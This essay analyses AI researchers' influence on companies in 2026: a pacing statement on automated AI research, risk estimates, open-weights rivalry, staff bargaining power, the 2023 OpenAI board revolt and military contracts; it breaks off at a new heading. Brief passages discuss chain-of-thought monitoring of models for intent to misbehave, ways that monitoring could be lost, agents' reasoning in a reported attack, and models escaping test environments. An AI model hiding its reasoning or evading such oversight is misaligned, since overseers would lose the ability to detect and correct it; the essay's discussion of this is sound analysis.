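Researchers agree most on the first step, which they can observe in their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models do more of that work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud no longer writes code and gives Claude high-level instructions instead.

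Interviews from the year before gave similar results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies at the time, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models first become very good at coding and then gradually become able to do research independently.

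The interviewees split roughly by employer on the second step, with academics more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet argue that each round of self-improvement will bring smaller gains, or that other constraints will limit self-improvement. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they know more from working with unreleased models. They may also be influenced by colleagues who expect a breakthrough, and by owning shares that would be worth more if one came. The interviews cannot separate these explanations.

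The sample leans towards people who already took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14 per cent accepted. They found some through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts, including a training programme for alignment researchers. They also used Claude, a model made by one of the companies under discussion, to categorise some of the answers. The fact that 20 of the 25 participants shared the worry is good evidence that it was common among people who study automated research, but weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

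Roughly a quarter of the 70 comments blame a race between companies or countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this view as a growing consensus in the industry. It holds that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk going first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

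Some well-placed people reject this. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. He argues that the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that continues also endangers itself, and one that stops makes it easier for the others to follow. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who is sceptical of the signers' motives, made a similar point. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes his reply: "It is their company. They could just stop."

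AI researchers also have no special authority on competition, because Haas tied experts' authority to their own domain. People who study states and markets are the ones to ask whether China would honour an agreement, or whether investors would desert a cautious company. The signers themselves disagree about China. Michael Thiessen of Google sees its stated interest in cooperation as an opening, while Alex Zhao of OpenAI expects an arms race in which both sides take terrible risks.

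Signers differ most over the remedy. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing means. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down means moving more research to safety without reducing the total amount. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

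So the wording does hide disagreement. One sympathetic reader, thezvi, calls the phrase about the need to "address emerging risks" maximally ambiguous on purpose, and believes that a more explicit text would have lost many signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, objected to this ambiguity. He argued that outsiders could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, when some signers mean that AI might replace humanity. He also thought it far too mild to say that a good future is "not guaranteed" when experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 per cent or more than 90 per cent. He argued that engineers would close a bridge at once over a dispute like that. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research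 accelerates out of control.

Soares praised the sentence about automated research as solid. It is the most specific claim in the text, and people who thought it far-fetched had a good reason not to sign. But a signature is weak evidence of belief. Sofia Liguori signed, and by October she was calling misaligned AI a distraction. She may have changed her mind or had her own reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

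"A real risk" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at about 40 per cent, and says his numbers change from day to day. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Irving gave about 50 per cent with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures concern different outcomes, periods and assumptions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

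Surveys reach people who don't volunteer their opinions in public. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question on the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The survey covered the whole field and predates the models that alarmed company staff in 2026, so it does not show what those staff believe now. The audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a similar question before the event started, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. The wording and the year also differed, but the higher figure is a reason to be cautious about samples of people who chose to attend.

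How much the spread in estimates matters depends on how strictly one reads Haas. If experts need only agree on the variables and how they are related, as in his comparison of experts' equations, two researchers who both think that automation speeds up progress while control lags behind share a causal belief, even if one puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 70. They will still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. Signers broadly agree on what produces the danger but not on what would reduce it, so they pass only half of the causal test.

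### Shared standards of evidence

The best evidence of common standards is a position paper that predates the statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, 41 people put their names to it, from organisations that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, METR and the British government's AI Security Institute. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Models wrote this text in ordinary language, so people or other models could read it for signs that a model intended to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this opportunity as "fragile" in its title. Developers could lose it by changing how they reward models in training, or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

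Here, competitors agreed on what counts as evidence of a model's intentions and what would spoil it. Others soon tried to make the standard measurable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive scores. Legibility measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Any capable language model can assign the scores from a published prompt, so companies could check each other's results. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used the same kind of evidence when they inferred the agents' motives from the agents' written reasoning.

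Researchers also share ways of measuring what models can do. Field and colleagues list several tests of whether AI can do machine-learning research, and METR measures the length of the tasks agents can complete. But models can become too capable for these tests to measure. Samuel Hammond, who writes on AI policy, pointed out in 2026 that METR could not evaluate models' autonomy on tasks longer than about 13 hours.

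There is no comparable measure of the danger itself. In his comment on the statement, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Thomas says he based his own 40 per cent figure on approximate "vibes". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta whose group works on tests of AI hacking, wants any decision about pacing to rest on rigorous, measurable assessments of risk, but nobody has agreed what those would be. Safety researchers do not meet this standard when they forecast catastrophe, but they do when they study how present models behave, and there they meet it better than Adler's nuclear strategists, who could test very little of their theory.

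### A common policy project

The signers do have a project, which is to build the means of slowing AI before anyone needs them. It appeals to people who disagree about nearly everything else, because someone who thinks a slowdown is unlikely can still want a plan for one. Song compares the project to critical infrastructure, which has to be ready before a crisis.

Beyond that, they soon disagree. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature conflicted because he opposes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Ball would begin with only the United States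 and China, while Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic thinks nothing will work unless everyone takes part.

One signer, Ullas Gargi of Meta, named the ozone treaty as an inspiring model. The signers are still far from matching it, because atmospheric scientists could tell governments which gases to limit, and the signers have no equivalent quantity to propose. A year earlier, Field and colleagues had similarly found their interviewees split on "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when a system crosses them. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency from AI companies. Wolfe also wants to start with transparency, in the form of public information about training, internal use and safeguards. It looks like the most promising second step, because researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion can support it too.

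The signers share a project in Haas's sense, but a limited one, and nobody knows whether they would still agree on a concrete proposal. It is too early to expect a finished treaty, since the American strategists waited more than a decade for theirs.

### Rival experts

Four days before the pacing statement, a group of companies published a letter that gave a different account of the danger. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Willison counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and, later, OpenAI. They argue that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that outsiders may never notice. If a few companies control the best models, they say, each becomes a single point of failure. They add that when anyone can examine a model, more people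 can find its flaws and build safeguards.

That claim combines a causal belief with a policy recommendation, and it contradicts the view that safety depends on a few developers keeping control. But the signatories are organisations, several of which profit when more people build on open models. Fortune (2026) described them as a coalition of technology companies that includes Palantir and Meta. In Haas's scheme they look more like an interest group than an epistemic community. Many independent researchers also favour open models for the reasons given in the letter, but the list of signatories does not show how many do or what else they believe.

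The two camps overlap. OpenAI backed both the open-weights letter and the pacing statement. Meta signed the letter, and its chief scientist signed the statement on the day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was full of doom. The Next Web describes a split within the industry, and there clearly was one at Meta, but a person can consistently want today's models to be open and automated research at the frontier to be slowed. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, but Amodei has said that the company never advocated a ban on open-weights models. Some signers of the pacing statement also share a concern of the open-weights camp. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private hands, beyond independent scrutiny.

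Researchers who put present harms first are a different kind of rival. They study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and the effects of automated decisions, and they usually blame the companies and public bodies that deploy flawed systems for their own ends. In their view, making a model easier to control does little good if its owner uses it badly. They also have an advantage under Cross's conditions, because they can measure how often a system misjudges one group of people, while forecasts that humans will lose control of AI remain contested.

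In 2020 Belfield counted these researchers as part of the same community. He listed OpenAI among the groups the AI community had founded, along with the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which study the social effects of AI. That made the field look more united than it was. The two groups could sign the same principles on "ethics and safety", but they disagree about what causes harm and which harms are urgent, and Haas's test depends on those beliefs.

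A few pacing signers have concerns on both sides of the gap. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside biological weapons and loss of control, and Surraco named labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. An anonymous signer from Meta thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models but feared that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals. For these three, slowing down or regulating AI serves several purposes. That helps to build a coalition, and it makes the signers more like Sabatier's advocacy coalition than a community with one theory of the problem.

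### Cross's conditions in 2026

Belfield expected the sense of crisis around AI to fade as the subject became familiar, unless technical breakthroughs kept raising new problems. They have, and AI now meets the condition of uncertainty and political prominence more clearly than it did in 2020. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of shock that leads officials to consult experts.

The signers' access to decision makers is harder to judge. They include a chief executive and several chief scientists, so some of the experts are themselves decision makers inside the companies. Their access was weaker in Washington, because the Trump administration had argued that international governance would hold the United States back against China. The signers presented their request as "building on" the government's existing monitoring of new models, which thezvi reads as a pitch to the White House.

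Belfield also thought that the terms of the debate would harden, leaving researchers to fight over later decisions. The signers partly avoided this by taking up a newer question, automated AI research, and by using a newer word, "pacing", which lacks the associations of "pause" or "shutdown". They also asked for tools, which sounds like the technical work on which experts usually do best. But a mechanism that could hold back the world's most valuable companies is political, even if its parts are technical. Opponents did not accept the technical framing, and some called any such coordination international tyranny.

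What Cross calls policy field coherence has improved because there is much better data on what models can do. But it has also worsened, because the pacing argument depends on how companies and states will behave under pressure, which nobody can measure in the same way. Belfield's figures on bias, by contrast, concerned systems already in use.

His doubts about cohesion were partly right. Researchers across the field disagree about explosive growth, open models and which harms come first, and most employees of frontier companies signed nothing. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that staff of fierce competitors agreed on a single text.

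A smaller group, the safety researchers, looks much more like what Haas described. They share methods and a fairly specific account of the danger. Haas proposed identifying members by looking for recurring names, and the same names do recur in this group. The 2025 paper on readable reasoning has 41 authors, at least 18 of whom also appear in akrolsmir's copy of the pacing list. The community extends well beyond the companies, and many of the other authors worked for governments, universities or nonprofits at the time. Members also remain part of it when they change employers. When the paper appeared, Korbak and Wang worked at the AI Security Institute and Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research. By July 2026 all three were at OpenAI.

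## Bargaining power: when an AI company has to listen to its staff

An AI company can reject its researchers' arguments and still do what they want because it needs to keep them. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind until August 2026, said in 2019 that there were too few researchers to meet demand, which gave each of them "a lot of power", and he advised them to "vote with their feet". Belfield opens his paper with the remark, and half of his analysis concerns this second source of influence, which requires no claim to expertise.

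He takes his definition of bargaining power from *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, by the American labour lawyers Dau-Schmidt and Ellis. One side has bargaining power if it can make disagreement costly for the other while keeping its own costs low. In a strike, the employer loses sales and the workers lose wages, and whoever can bear the loss longer gets more of what they want. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis point out that bargaining is not a "detached inquiry" into truth or justice. An engineer with a poor argument may therefore have more bargaining power than a researcher with excellent evidence of a danger.

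Belfield also uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (objecting from within) and exit (leaving). Managers have more reason to listen to an objector who could easily get another job. Employees' demands can go beyond pay. In the United States, employee groups in highly educated workforces were largely responsible for companies taking public positions on gay and transgender rights.

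Most economic models of bargaining cover only wages, and Dau-Schmidt and Ellis call them "mere caricatures". Wage disputes are also easier to settle than, for example, disputes over a military contract, because the two sides can meet halfway on pay. A company either signs the contract or doesn't, though it can negotiate the terms.

### Belfield's five factors, in 2020 and now

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five economic factors that determine whether workers or employers have more bargaining power. Belfield thought four favoured AI staff and one favoured their employers.

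**The product.** A strike hurts more if the employer cannot stockpile what it sells. Belfield thought this helped AI staff, because software needs constant maintenance. He added his own point that companies selling to the public, such as Google, have more to fear from bad publicity than companies with a few large clients, such as Palantir.

A finished AI model is partly like a stockpile, because it keeps running when the people who made it stop working. But it loses value quickly once competitors have something better. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls being at the frontier "priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

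The organisers of DeepMind's union drive have designed a "research strike", in which staff would stop work likely to improve Gemini significantly but keep making small updates so that managers did not notice. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes the Guardian's description of the plan. Fortune (2026) also lists research strikes as part of the union's campaign against military contracts. Strikers would keep their wages, so the tactic would cost them little. It is harder to use in bargaining, however, because a company will not make concessions to end a strike it cannot detect. The organisers would have to announce the strike, and managers would then start looking for it.

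Belfield's point about publicity is weaker than it was, because the companies now also sell to the Pentagon, a large client that wants the opposite of what many staff want. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and five others agreed to classified Pentagon work for "any lawful use".

**The structure of bargaining.** In a dispute between a union and an employer, the larger side can outlast the smaller one. Belfield judged that this factor favoured the companies, because few of their staff belonged to unions and secrecy agreements kept many of them quiet. It still favours the companies, since the roughly 1,000 DeepMind staff whom the British unions could represent face a parent company that plans to spend around $205 billion on infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

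In the United States, only 1.3 per cent of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with 6 per cent across the private sector, according to Andrias, a law professor at Columbia. The usual explanation is tech culture, in which workers see themselves as professionals on the same side as management, believe in the company's mission and enjoy pay and conditions that other workers envy. Andrias cites recent research suggesting that this culture can also bring workers together. Many chose the industry because they thought technology would benefit society, so they feel betrayed when their employer builds targeting systems or uses their expertise to train their replacements.

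She puts more weight on the law. American employers can delay recognising a union for months or years with legal challenges, and those who illegally dismiss organisers face very weak penalties. Employers also have no duty to bargain with anyone but their own employees, although many companies contribute to a single AI product. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis point out that American labour law excludes supervisors and managers, and that the courts and the labour board read those exceptions broadly enough to cover many professionals and people with only slight supervisory duties. A senior researcher who directs a team could therefore have no protected right to join a union, even if they are very hard to replace.

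**The technology of production.** An employer can withstand a strike if managers and a few defectors can keep things running. Belfield thought AI companies could not do this because they depended on highly skilled people. He expected this to change slightly if they moved from research towards routine implementation. AI now does much of the work. It wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, though human developers still reviewed it.

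Staff have more bargaining power when they are hard to replace. Belfield found estimates of the number of AI specialists ranging from 22,400 to 300,000. That range is too wide to be much use, so he treated high salaries as better evidence of a shortage. He expected universities to produce many more specialists but could not say whether demand would grow even faster.

The bargaining power of leading AI researchers has evidently grown. Lovely writes that they can now command packages worth a billion dollars, up from millions in 2018. Only a handful of people can be in that position, and their pay is weak evidence of the bargaining power of the typical engineer, who has watched the technology industry lay people off for years.

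High pay shows that staff are scarce, but employers can also use it to weaken staff resistance. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about how it would use their inventions. Lovely reports that Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and that they stayed.

Share listings could shift bargaining power again. In early November 2026, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month in what could be the largest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A public dispute with staff just before a listing can do a company a lot of harm, but employees who hold shares would lose out too. Once employees are free to sell, they can afford to leave, and the company loses one way of keeping them. How much this matters at Anthropic depends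 on how its shares are distributed among the staff and when they may sell.

**Commitment to collective action** is whether people hold firm when the employer resists. Belfield thought AI staff were fairly committed. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI said they had left a company over products they considered harmful to society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers.

Many employees signed letters in 2026, but their signatures don't show whether they would persist under pressure. Lovely counts nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI among the signatories of the February letter against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Employees risk less by signing a letter than by striking or resigning. Going further has also become riskier since Google dismissed 50 employees over the Project Nimbus protests in 2024.

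### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company can sign a contract that would earn it $200 million in profit. Ten researchers who run the training of its next model say they will leave if it signs. Managers expect that losing all ten would delay the model by three months, at a cost of $150 million a month. Signing would cost $450 million to gain $200 million, so the company should turn the contract down.

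Managers cannot be sure that the researchers mean it, so they have to allow for the chance that nobody leaves. If they care only about money, they should sign when

contract profit > chance that the researchers leave × months of delay × cost per month.

With these figures, the two sides are equal when managers think the chance of the researchers leaving is 200 ÷ 450, or about 44 per cent. If managers think the chance is higher, the researchers win. The table compares several situations.

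| Situation | Expected cost of signing | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The ten will certainly leave | $450 million | Refuse the contract |
| Managers see a 40 per cent chance that the ten will leave | $180 million | Sign |
| The ten will certainly leave, but others can take over and cut the delay to one month | $150 million | Sign |
| 2,000 other employees sign a letter, and 20 who are easy to replace leave | $50 million ($20 million for hiring, $30 million for bad publicity) | Sign |

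So ten people can achieve what a letter with 2,000 signatures cannot, though the letter may still help if it changes what managers expect the ten to do. Suppose the ten also sign, and the support of so many colleagues persuades managers that the chance that the ten will leave is 60 per cent instead of 40. The expected cost then rises from $180 million to $270 million, and the company should refuse.

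The company can also try to buy the researchers off. If it pays each of them $10 million to stay, it spends $100 million and keeps half of the profit. This fails if they care more about the contract than the money. If each would give up $20 million in shares by leaving, managers may not believe their threat to quit, unless a competitor offers to make up the loss.

Even irreplaceable researchers will lose if the stakes are high enough. If the contract were worth $1 billion, the company would sign it and accept the delay. So staff have a better chance of stopping a side project than of changing a company's main business. Lovely expects AI workers to have a lot of influence over Pentagon contracts, but he doesn't expect them to turn their employers away from their main goal of automating human work.

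Staff who win at one company also can't stop the customer from going to another. After Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took it over. Lovely argues that workers at the other companies have leverage too, and that one refusal sets an example. But hard-to-replace staff at each of those companies would have to make the same threat, and the last company willing to sign could probably charge more.

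### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

Staff at an AI company have never shown more power than in November 2023, when they forced out most of OpenAI's board. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, ahead of any duty to investors. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving no examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day.

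Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting on some of the reasons. Altman had allegedly misled directors, most notably by giving one the false impression that Tasha McCauley, another director, wanted Helen Toner removed from the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives.

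Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed, and the board hired an interim chief executive from outside. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would employ Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. The same day, OpenAI staff published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. About 95 per cent of the staff eventually signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

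Microsoft's offer explains much of the speed of the board's reversal. People who threaten to resign usually risk their income, their shares and the chance to finish their work. These employees could move together, under the same leaders, to an investor that already had access to OpenAI's technology. The board faced losing nearly everyone at once, and no employer can replace 700 people in a week. According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The threat would have had little force if the directors had been prepared for that, but they gave way within two days.

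People still disagree about why so many signed. One explanation is loyalty, since many staff had worked with Altman for years and had heard only an unexplained accusation against him from the board. Money may also have mattered, because employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put it at risk. In the letter, the signers accused the board of endangering OpenAI's mission. Staff who thought OpenAI was the safest place to develop powerful AI had a sincere reason to keep the company intact, but that motive fits less well with a threat to move to Microsoft, an ordinary company with no nonprofit in charge. Some of the later signers may have been following their colleagues, since once most of the staff had signed, anyone who stayed behind risked losing both a working employer and Altman's goodwill.

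Any of these motives could lead someone to sign, and one person can have several. Comparing employees who stood to make a lot from the share sale with recent hires who stood to make little would help to separate the motives, but about 95 per cent signed, so there was hardly any variation to explain.

Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike, all known for their concern about safety, appear not to have signed the staff letter, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left the company by mid-May 2024. Aschenbrenner was reportedly dismissed for leaking information, and Kokotajlo gave up his shares so that he could criticise the company. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had been given no confidential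 way to send the investigators information.

The revolt shows that a board cannot run an AI company against the wishes of nearly all its staff. It is much weaker evidence that staff can overrule their managers, because the chief executive, most senior managers and the main investor, Microsoft, were on the same side as the staff. If a group of researchers wanted to delay a product for safety reasons, all three would probably oppose them, and Microsoft would have no reason to offer them jobs.

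### Whether staff power is near its peak

Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI researchers are trying to make themselves obsolete. Companies cannot yet train better models without researchers, which gives researchers power over what the industry does. If AI learns to do all the research, companies can buy computer chips instead of hiring people. "Your leverage goes away first, then ours," he wrote. Some people expected AI to reach that point before the end of 2026. Lovely thought it would take longer, but he urged staff to use their power while they had it.

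The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic by the evaluator METR, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty.

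Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and seldom does whole projects alone, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up each person's own tasks does not make the whole company 12 times faster.

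The public cannot check much of this. METR had access to internal test scores, training data and about 15 interviews, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors speed up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints METR's summary of the records it received, which include headcounts and data that attribute progress to particular members of staff. A company with such records can better estimate how much a particular employee's departure would hurt it, which is the number managers need in the worked example, but the employee may not know that number.

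Google DeepMind's figures suggest that its engineers are still needed. According to its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, AI wrote more than 75 per cent of production code, but only 11.9 per cent of code changes in September 2026 involved minimal human input. For the rest, a person had to steer the work or contribute directly. Tamindir says AI agents at Google run experiments and test hypotheses, while human researchers set the goals and decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Kavukcuoglu attributes Google's recent gains to AI's help in building its successors, and says people will continue to oversee the process because of the risk of losing control.

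The 88 per cent figure is a limited measure of leverage because it counts changes to code, giving a small correction the same weight as a decision about the design of a model. It also shows only that Google needs someone to do the steering. If a newly hired engineer with good AI tools can do it, the engineer who does it now gains little leverage by threatening to leave. METR's estimates do not fill this gap, because they measure how fast Anthropic is moving, not how much it would slow down without certain people. The most direct evidence would be what happens to a company's research after several key people leave together.

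In the meantime, AI could make some researchers more powerful. In the worked example, suppose that AI doubles the speed of the whole industry, so that a month's delay costs the company $300 million instead of $150 million, and that the remaining staff can use AI to get the model out only one month late after the ten researchers leave. Signing would then cost $300 million, so the company should still refuse a $200 million contract. If AI helps enough to reduce the delay to two weeks, the cost falls to about $150 million and the company should sign. The researchers' power therefore depends on whether AI raises the cost of each month's delay faster than it shortens the delay caused by their leaving.

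Judging by the evidence from Google and Anthropic, this probably affects two groups of staff differently. People who mostly write code to someone else's plan are already easier to do without. Those who choose the research directions have kept their leverage and may have gained more. Lovely's claim looks right for the first group but is premature for the second, whose members are far fewer, more senior and likely to own more shares each.

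How long staff will keep their bargaining power depends on how soon AI can do their work, which is uncertain. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and is not confident. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports a deeper division among experts at a July 2025 workshop. It describes some observers who see the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The acceleration since then supports the first view, though it does not show that the last human tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

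Employees could also lose leverage before AI can replace any of them, because leverage depends on what managers expect. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis describe a similar effect from global outsourcing. Once employers could send work abroad, strikers risked losing their jobs even if they were more productive than their replacements, and unions lost power across the developed world. An AI company that expects to automate its research within a year may decide to put up with a few months of disruption.

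Staff who expect to lose their leverage can try to use it now to secure lasting rules. Hollywood's writers and actors, as Andrias notes, used strikes to win limits on how studios could use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. DeepMind's organisers want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects. That right will be worth little to people whose work the company no longer needs. An ethics body could outlast their leverage, but only if someone can make the company keep it. DeepMind's founders had another buyer waiting when they sold to Google in 2014, and they got a promise of an ethics board. According to Lovely, the board met only in 2015.

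## Refusing military work: Google in 2018 and the Pentagon contracts of 2026

Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after staff objected, but in 2026 it signed another within hours of a staff letter opposing it. Between the two disputes, Belfield explained the first in a short appendix on "veto players", an idea from the study of legislatures. The second dispute is a good test of his explanation.

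### What a veto player is

A veto player is a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. Examples include a president who can refuse to sign a bill and a party that could bring down a coalition government. According to the political scientist George Tsebelis, whom Belfield follows, change gets harder as there are more veto players, as their aims diverge, and as each group becomes more united.

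An invented scale illustrates this, with 0 meaning no military work at an AI company and 10 meaning any lawful military use. The company is now at 0, the government wants 10, managers want 6 and staff want 1. Each side accepts a change only if the result is closer to its ideal than 0 is. Managers would accept 10 because it is four steps from their ideal, while 0 is six steps away. The government can therefore get 10 if only managers have to agree, but nothing above 2 can pass if staff must agree too.

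The distance between the sides also matters, since staff who wanted 4 would accept anything below 8. Cohesion matters as well, because if 60 per cent of staff want 5, the rest want 1 and the majority decides, the group will accept almost anything.

Belfield applied this to the American dispute over military AI. When he wrote, few leading AI organisations were developing autonomous weapons for the US government. Officials and some managers wanted that to change, but many employees did not. He thought the 2018 protests surprised managers and officials because they had believed they were in a two-player game and had not counted employees as a third player. He judged that the sides were far apart and that staff were fairly united, though staff disagreed among themselves about how much military work was acceptable. He thought the ethics principles the Pentagon was then drafting might bring the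 sides closer.

Staff have no formal vote on contracts, however. They are veto players only if the company cannot do the work without their agreement or cannot withstand a dispute with them, so their veto depends on their bargaining power. A veto also only preserves the status quo. If a company has reached 10 on the scale, staff who want 1 need managers and the government to agree to a change, so even a real veto would help them block a new contract but not get out of an old one.

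### Project Maven

In June 2018, two months after about 3,000 employees signed the letter against Project Maven, Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles. These ruled out AI for weapons mainly intended to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner puts the contract's value at $10 billion and attributes the withdrawal to the new principles.

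Maven fits Belfield's account well. Managers and the Pentagon had agreed on the work, staff had not, and the work at Google ended. But the staff also had an advantage because the contract was due for renewal. Managers had to actively decide to continue, and if they did nothing, the work would end as the staff wanted.

It is also unclear why managers gave way. They may have feared resignations or bad publicity, or had doubts of their own. Belfield infers the staff's power mainly from the result, which would be the same in each case.

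Maven continued under Palantir, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the US has used it for targeting in the Iran war. Belfield's claim was about whether leading AI companies in general would work with the military. Staff delayed these companies' move into military work but did not prevent it.

### What changed at Google before 2026

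Google's next big dispute over military work was about Project Nimbus, a contract that was already running. Under this $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. The contract continued after the protests of 2024. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) counts 28 dismissals over those protests, fewer than Lovely's 50, probably because Google dismissed people in more than one round.

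The dismissals also publicised the cause. Liguori first heard of Nimbus through them, according to HR NEWS. The London office had no movement against the contract at the time, but two years later she was helping to organise one.

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. A year later, Turner pointed colleagues to press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work and was close to a deal on classified work. The company was no longer near 0 on the invented scale, and staff who wanted to restore the old limits now needed managers to agree.

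### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

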